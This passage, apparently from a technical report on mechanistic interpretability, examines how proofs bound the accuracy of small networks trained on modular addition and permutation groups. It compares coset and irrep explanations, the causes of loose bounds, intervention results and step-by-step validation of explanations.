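A more detailed explanation moves some of the residue into the idealized network. For modular addition, the obvious candidate is the secondary frequency. If it accounts for 2.3% of the variance of a neuron's input, as the strength β = 0.36 implies, the unexplained part falls from 4% to 1.7%, and the length of the residue falls from 20% to 13%. The minimum margin improves more, rising from 0.34 to 1.01. The explanation must then include an extra amplitude and phase for each neuron, and the quadrature bound becomes looser because the curve is steeper.

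Adding more waves has diminishing returns, since the fourth-largest waves follow no known pattern. The verifier can include them anyway, but each wave adds an amplitude and a phase for every neuron, and with all 29 frequencies the explanation is as long as the weights. The margins would also depend on more than d and e, so the proof would no longer reduce to 870 cases.

A verifier can instead calculate part of the residue's effect exactly. The linear half of the ReLU doesn't distort the residue in the input weights, so the verifier can tabulate the residue's effect on the logits along with the rest of that half. Only the absolute-value half needs a worst-case estimate, which halves the bound for the input weights, from 3.4 to 1.7 in the example above. The total falls from 5.8 to 4.1, which is still about twice the lead. Building the table takes as much computation as one pass over all input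 pairs.

Measuring the residue separately for each input number takes much less computation. Suppose that in a clock network with margin 2.11, the residue attached to a number can reduce the lead by up to 0.9 for 49 of the 59 numbers and by up to 1.3 for the other ten. A single bound for all pairs must allow for a loss of 2.6, which exceeds the margin, so it certifies no pairs. If the verifier instead adds the limits for the two numbers in each pair, the loss is at most 1.8 for any pair from the first group, which certifies 49² = 2,401 pairs, or 69%. The verifier measures 59 lists of 512 weights once and then does 3,481 additions. This method helps only if the residue is concentrated on some of the numbers.

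The bound also depends on how the verifier combines separate worst cases. Suppose it must bound f(x, y) + g(y, z) from below without trying every combination of x, y and z. It could minimize f and g separately, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, so their sum may be far too low. Gross and colleagues reduce this error with what they call the mean+diff trick. They split f into its average over x, which depends only on y, and a remainder. They add the average to g before minimizing, so that both use the same y, and minimize the remainder separately. This raised their mean accuracy bound for one type of proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations. The trick works when f varies much less with x than with y. It could also apply to the skip connection in modular addition, where the two tables share the candidate answer c.

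For a pizza network, the verifier can run the trained network on the weak classes. At δ = 0.25, four classes fail, with 472 pairs in total. Running the network on these pairs takes 13.6% as much computation as brute force and raises the accuracy bound from 86.4% to 100%, provided the network answers them all correctly.

The verifier can also do this with far less computation, because the correct answer still leads most wrong answers in a weak class by a large enough margin. In classes 4, 7 and 27, its lead is less than 0.5 only over the rivals at one value of d and its negative. In class 12, this happens at two values of d and their negatives. The verifier therefore needs three logits per pair in the first three classes and five in class 12. Once it has the neuron outputs, this takes about 850,000 multiply-adds, or 0.8% of the computation for brute force. At δ = 0.5, however, 15 classes fail,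 containing more than half of all pairs, and more rivals in each class need checking. A clock network has no weak classes to single out, though a verifier could still check only the closest rivals.

Weights with less residue outside the Fourier frequencies would tighten all of these bounds. Gross and colleagues found that networks whose attention scores follow the main pattern more closely tend to have tighter accuracy bounds for the same type of proof. In the clearest case, the bound as a share of true accuracy rose by about two percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest. This relationship explains 41% of the variation among networks, so other differences matter too.

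The slides for a talk by Gross and colleagues list fine-tuning (further training aimed at a particular property) as a possible way to stop errors from compounding. Longer training might clean up the weights, since in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, each neuron's Fourier coefficients gradually become sparse during training until a single frequency remains. But this isn't guaranteed for every setup, and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* gives the exception of a ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay. Training also takes much longer than the proof. One network took Yip and colleagues 11 to 12 minutes to train on a graphics processor, while brute force takes well under a second.

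Retraining also means that the proof covers the cleaned network, not the original. In the extreme case, one could replace all the weights with idealized ones, leaving no residue to bound. That would be useful for deploying a verified network, but it wouldn't show how accurate the original network is.

No one appears to have tested any of these changes in a complete proof for modular addition. Recent work such as *Interactions between crosscoder features* is mostly about a different obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand.

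The last option is to replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. Gross and colleagues suggest this as future work, using heuristic arguments that treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related. For the example with 96% and 98% of the variance explained, the estimated change in the lead would fall from 5.8 to 0.17, or to about 0.8 allowing for the most unfavorable of 205,379 combinations. The pair would then pass easily, but the result would no longer be a proof, because the estimate could exceed the true accuracy if the residue happened to consistently reduce the lead of the correct answers.

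The theorem of Wang and colleagues on random phases has a similar limit, because its probability is over randomly drawn phases, while a trained network's phases come from training.

Gross and colleagues tested how well a random model describes real residue. The entries of the four residual matrices looked close to normally distributed. The researchers replaced them with random values from the same distribution, multiplied the matrices, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In the trained network it was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the random estimate would have been 29% too low. The errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues think this is because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the next number in the list, so training tolerates more error there.

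## Networks for which the explanation itself fails

In the calculations so far, the trained network ran the same circuit as the idealized one, with some residue added. But 45 of the 100 S5 networks that Wu and colleagues trained multiply permutations correctly with weights that don't form the circuit the proof describes, so a sharper bound on the residue would not produce a guarantee for them.

For the other 55 networks, the leftover weights behave like noise and slightly increase the loss. When Wu and colleagues replaced all the weights in each of these networks with idealized ones, the loss fell every time.

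The unexplained networks differ from the explained ones in how their neurons fit together, so inspecting neurons one at a time doesn't separate them. In all the networks, each neuron follows a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues claim, and has nearly constant weights on cosets, as Stander and colleagues claim. Wu and colleagues found this difference by asking why so many bounds were 0%. They identified two kinds of failure but don't report how many networks have each.

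### Projection vectors that vary between neurons

The symmetry proof removes x and y from the ReLU by substituting c = ρ(x^-1)b and c' = ρ(y)b', which works only if all neurons share one projection vector a. If each pair (b, b') has its own vector a(b, b'), the input to the ReLU becomes

a( ρ(x)c, ρ(y^-1)c' ) · (c - c').

The permutations x and y now determine which vector appears, so the logits depend on more than x^-1 z y^-1. The margin on the pair (e, e) therefore no longer guarantees anything about the other 14,399 pairs.

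If just one neuron in the evenly spaced circuit, the one for (b_1, b_5), uses -a in place of a, it is off on the 5,760 input pairs where it should be on. On each of those pairs, the correct answer ties with a wrong one, just as it would if the neuron were missing.

Milder variation does not reduce accuracy. Suppose every neuron has its own five values t_1 to t_5, but all neurons agree on their order. A wrong answer corresponds to a rearrangement of the five numbers, and every rearrangement puts a higher-valued number in place of a lower-valued one at least once. At least one neuron therefore lowers the wrong answer's score relative to the correct one, and no neuron raises it. The correct answer scores highest on every input pair, by at least the smallest gap between two values in any neuron. This follows from the circuit formula for the standard irrep, though Wu and colleagues don't discuss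 it. A network can therefore lose the symmetry and still answer every pair correctly, and a verifier could certify this by checking the order of the values in each neuron. It is unknown whether the failed networks keep a common order. Their projection vectors all lie in a two-dimensional plane of the four-dimensional space, so the variation has some unexplained structure.

The existing verifier accounts for the variation however an explanation represents it. An explanation that lists the different vectors fails the check that they are equal. Listing their average instead passes the check but leaves the variation as residue.

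Across the 100 networks, those with more variation in their projection vectors tend to have higher loss and larger weights. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training ended in a poor local minimum, a state that small changes to the weights can't improve. They also offer a heuristic reason why most networks end up with a shared vector. A shared vector gives every input pair the same margin, a property that Morwani and colleagues proved for networks with the largest possible margin. A network with unequal margins has to enlarge all its weights to raise its smallest margins, which would account for the larger weights.

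Theory explains only part of why the projection vector is shared. The alignment relations in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* imply that a single neuron's left and right weights end up with the same projection vector. But the theorem describes early training, when the logits are small and each neuron contributes separately to the loss. Nothing at that stage draws the vectors of different neurons together, so any agreement between them must develop later in training, which doesn't always happen.

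### Missing pairs in the double sum

In the other kind of failure, the network has no neuron for some pairs (b, b'). After the substitution, the positions of the missing terms in the sum depend on x and y, which breaks the symmetry even when all neurons share one projection vector.

Missing pairs are more common in groups whose rho-sets are large relative to the group. They occur much more often in networks trained on S4 (the 24 permutations of four objects) or A5 (the 60 even permutations of five objects) than in networks trained on S5 (all 120 permutations of five objects). The rho-sets include the four corners of a tetrahedron for S4 and the 12 corners of an icosahedron for A5, compared with five vectors for S5.

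The icosahedron has 144 ordered pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues gave these networks 256 neurons, twice as many as in S5, and reduced the weight decay, partly to make missing pairs less common. Neither change had a significant effect. Since 256 neurons are enough for one complete icosahedron circuit, a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason pairs are missing.

Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the double sum by an integral. If so, the explanation fails less severely for them, because the proposed circuit would describe the neurons correctly and its only error would be treating the sum as exact.

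### Why the coset verifier returned 0%

The verifier built on cosets failed on all 100 networks, including the 55 that the rho-set circuit explains. Its explanation assigns each neuron a subgroup and an element, which together determine a coset of answers. The neuron's input should be zero when the product xy lies in that coset, and its output weights should be lower for answers inside the coset than outside it.

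Because this does not determine the sizes of the weights, the verifier reads the weights, averages them over cosets and assumes the worst case that remains possible. For each coset, it finds the smallest total output that the coset's assigned neurons produce on any pair whose product lies outside that coset. It then adds up what these minimum outputs contribute to the correct answer's lead.

For the evenly spaced circuit with 25 neurons, the verifier would return 0%, even though the circuit is always right and fits the coset description exactly. Each neuron is off on ten of the 20 combinations where the product lies outside its coset, so every minimum is 0 and so is the verifier's margin. Two neurons separate the correct answer from a wrong answer that differs by one swap, and whenever one of them is off, the other is on. But the verifier minimizes each separately, so it allows for both being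 off at once.

Adding 25 neurons with the opposite signs solves this problem. The two outputs for each coset then add up to an absolute value, the minimum rises from 0 to 2, and adding up the contributions gives a margin of 4, which is exact. Wu and colleagues found positive margins in trained networks, presumably because those networks have neurons of both signs. (Their printed formula would give 8 here, because it counts the minimum once for each neuron that shares a coset. This error favors the coset explanation, so it can't be the cause of the 0%.)

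Several choices help explain why the residue bound still exceeded these margins. The labeling procedure picks the largest subgroup that leaves less than 1% of a neuron's weight variance unexplained, so the residue's length can be up to 10% of the length of the variation in the weights. In the evenly spaced circuit, errors of 2% in length were enough to break the half-margin rule. The verifier also gives each output weight a single value for all answers outside the coset, so any other pattern in those weights counts as error. Finally, it groups the input pairs by their product and uses the worst pair in each group, so one bad pair prevents it from certifying any of the 120 pairs with that product.

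The bias made the problem worse. Stander and colleagues don't mention it in their account, so the coset verifier sets it to zero in the idealized network, and the whole difference between the bias's largest and smallest entries would count as error for every pair. This difference is large in trained networks because the bias is part of the sign circuit and takes opposite values on even and odd permutations.

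Wu and colleagues therefore trained separate networks without a bias for the coset experiments, but the bounds remained vacuous because the output weights now produced the same effect as the bias. In the evenly spaced circuit, the neuron outputs add up to 40 on every input pair. Adding 1/40 to every output weight for the even permutations and subtracting 1/40 from every output weight for the odd ones therefore has the same effect as biases of +1 and -1, respectively. The weights are then no longer constant outside the coset, and the bias's effect reappears as residue.

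Wu and colleagues don't claim that the 0% bound refutes the coset account. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic. The 25-neuron example supports this caution, since the explanation is true there and the bound is still 0%.

### Interventions on addition modulo 53

The table compares the interventions of Stander and colleagues on S5 networks with the same interventions by Wu and colleagues on 128 networks that add modulo 53, where exact cosets can't explain the result:

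| Intervention | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss | S5: accuracy | S5: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 | 99.99% | 0.00000197 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 99.69% | 0.0663 | 100% | 0.00000197 |
| Reverse the sign of the left one | 0.00% | 17.2 | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
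| Add noise with mean 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean -1 | 83.17% | 0.780 | 98% | 0.0021 |

The losses modulo 53 start higher because the researchers trained those networks for fewer steps. Apart from that, every intervention that harms one kind of network harms the other. (The paper's notation for the last row contains a negative variance, presumably a misprint for a negative mean.)

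Most of these effects follow from properties the two circuits share. In both, only the absolute-value half of the ReLU contributes to the result. Reversing both signs leaves absolute values unchanged, and replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles the useful signal. The embedding swap leaves the next layer's weights in place, so each part of that layer receives an embedding it was not trained on.

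In modular addition, reversing one sign shifts one of a neuron's input waves by half a turn. The output phase then differs by half a turn from the sum of the input phases, which turns cos(w_k d) into -cos(w_k d) in the logits. The correct answer now gets the lowest score, so accuracy falls to 0.00% rather than the 1.9% expected from guessing.

McCracken and colleagues would dispute the claim that a network modulo 53 can't use cosets. They define an approximate coset as a run of neighboring numbers on the circle of one frequency. For frequency 12 at p = 59, neighbors differ by 5, since 12 × 5 = 60. A neuron whose wave peaks at 0 has positive weights at 0, ±5, ±10, and so on up to ±70 (modulo 59), 29 numbers in all. They prove that first-layer neurons activate only on such sets if their weights are perfect waves, and they describe the whole network as intersecting these sets to find the answer.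 On this view, networks for modular addition and for permutations run versions of one algorithm, which would explain why they respond alike to the interventions.

The wider definition loses the property that made cosets useful for a proof. On an exact coset, a neuron's weight is constant, so checking one element is enough for all of them. On the approximate coset above, the weight falls from 1 at the center to 0.08 at the edges. The theorem also describes only where a neuron is on, not how strongly it responds, and the lack of that information was already a problem for the coset verifier. McCracken and colleagues ran their experiments on modular addition and leave the extension to other groups as a conjecture.

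### Checking an explanation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proposed a more systematic test and applied it to the explanation that Nanda and colleagues gave for addition modulo 113. They divide the network and the explanation into matching steps. One set of maps translates the network's activations into the quantities in the explanation, and another set translates them back. Four axioms then limit the share of inputs, ε, on which the two may disagree:

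- Prefix equivalence compares the explanation with the network's activations after running the explanation from the start up to a given step.
- Component equivalence makes the same comparison for one step at a time, starting from the network's own activations.
- Prefix replaceability substitutes the explanation's values for the network's after all steps so far, and compares the final answers.
- Component replaceability does this for a single step.

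Nanda and colleagues had provided evidence similar to that from the two component tests, but they had no equivalent of the prefix tests, which show whether small errors build up from step to step.

For modular addition, the steps are embedding the inputs, computing cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)), and choosing the answer. Palumbo and colleagues found no disagreement on their test pairs and report ε as 0.000335, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With no failures, this figure implies about 8,940 test pairs, which matches the 70% of the 113² pairs that Nanda and colleagues held out from training. The check therefore runs the network on most of the input table, but gives a statistical estimate rather than the guarantee a verifier would provide.

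The perfect score also depends on what counts as agreement. The second step produces ten continuous numbers, which never match exactly. Palumbo and colleagues treat two sets of values as equal if they have the same effect on everything that follows, in both the network and the explanation. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, ε for the equivalence axioms rose to 1, its maximum. They acknowledge that the lenient rule ignores differences that don't matter for the answer but also weakens the test of the network's internal steps.

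Ordinary approximation error would also cause the failure under rounding, so the failure doesn't mean that the explanation is wrong. In the five-frequency network, Nanda and colleagues left 1.8% to 6.8% of the variance in the corresponding directions unexplained, which for a cosine means a typical error of about 0.1 or more. With random errors of 0.1, a number rounds to the same tenth only about 37% of the time, and all ten numbers match on roughly one pair in 21,000.

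Judging explanations only by how well they predict a network's final answers can favor the wrong explanation of what happens inside. Palumbo and colleagues also studied a transformer that decides whether a list of conditions of the form "A or B" can all hold at once, and they had two explanations for its neurons. The simpler one failed to match the neurons' states on up to 31% of inputs, compared with 18% for the more detailed one. But it predicted the network's answers better, with an error rate of at most 0.3%, compared with 1.3%.

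### Irreps against cosets on a matched pair of groups

An informal 2026 experiment, which was not peer-reviewed, tried to separate the irrep and coset accounts directly. It used two groups of 104 elements each, the dihedral group of rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon and the dicyclic group. Their irreps have the same traces, but the dihedral group has 53 subgroups of two elements while the dicyclic group has only one.

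The researcher trained small transformers on both groups from 138 starting points and analyzed the 105 for which both networks generalized. The researcher then used a simple classifier to predict from a network's activations which coset the product belongs to. It did no better than a prediction based only on the irreps the network uses, so the cosets added no information. Networks with one hidden layer gave a similar result. A second measure, the share of logit variance that the full irrep matrices explain beyond their traces, was 6.3% for the dihedral group and 3.8% for the dicyclic group. The researcher had predicted a larger share for the dicyclic group and could not explain the result.

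This experiment doesn't settle the dispute. Its classifier covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The subgroup of S5 that leaves 5 in place isn't normal, so the test omits the kind of subgroup on which Stander and colleagues based their account. The network also may not use the information that the classifier decodes from its activations, and the experiment covers only one pair of groups.

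The two accounts are also compatible at the level of single neurons. The rho-set circuit needs weights that fit both, which would mean that irreps already contain the coset information. However, the circuit that Wu and colleagues verified only partly covers the dicyclic group, because about half of the group's two-dimensional irreps are quaternionic, meaning they can't be written with real 2 × 2 matrices. In preliminary work on such irreps, Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's weights combine four vector pairs, compared with one in the S5 networks.

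### What bounds and interventions allow one to infer

A tight bound proves that the network is accurate, but it supports only the parts of the explanation that the proof uses. The cubic proof of Gross and colleagues, for example, supports little beyond the claim that the network attends to one number. The rho-set proof supports more, because it relies on the shared projection vector, the complete set of pairs and the match between input and output weights. A bound near 100% from this proof is good evidence that a network has all three, at least approximately.

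A loose bound can have three causes: the network runs a different circuit, the residue is truly too large, or the estimate is too conservative. In small networks, researchers can identify the cause by first checking the circuit's conditions, as Wu and colleagues did when they found varying vectors and missing pairs. If the conditions hold, they can compute the exact change in every logit by brute force and compare it with the margin. If the change is small enough and the bound still fails, the estimate is too conservative. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the ten explained S5 networks with bounds below 95% would be natural candidates for it.

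A successful intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value can't distinguish the coset explanation from the wave explanation, since both predict an improvement. A failed intervention is more informative. If accuracy had collapsed after that replacement, both explanations would have been wrong about the linear half of the ReLU.
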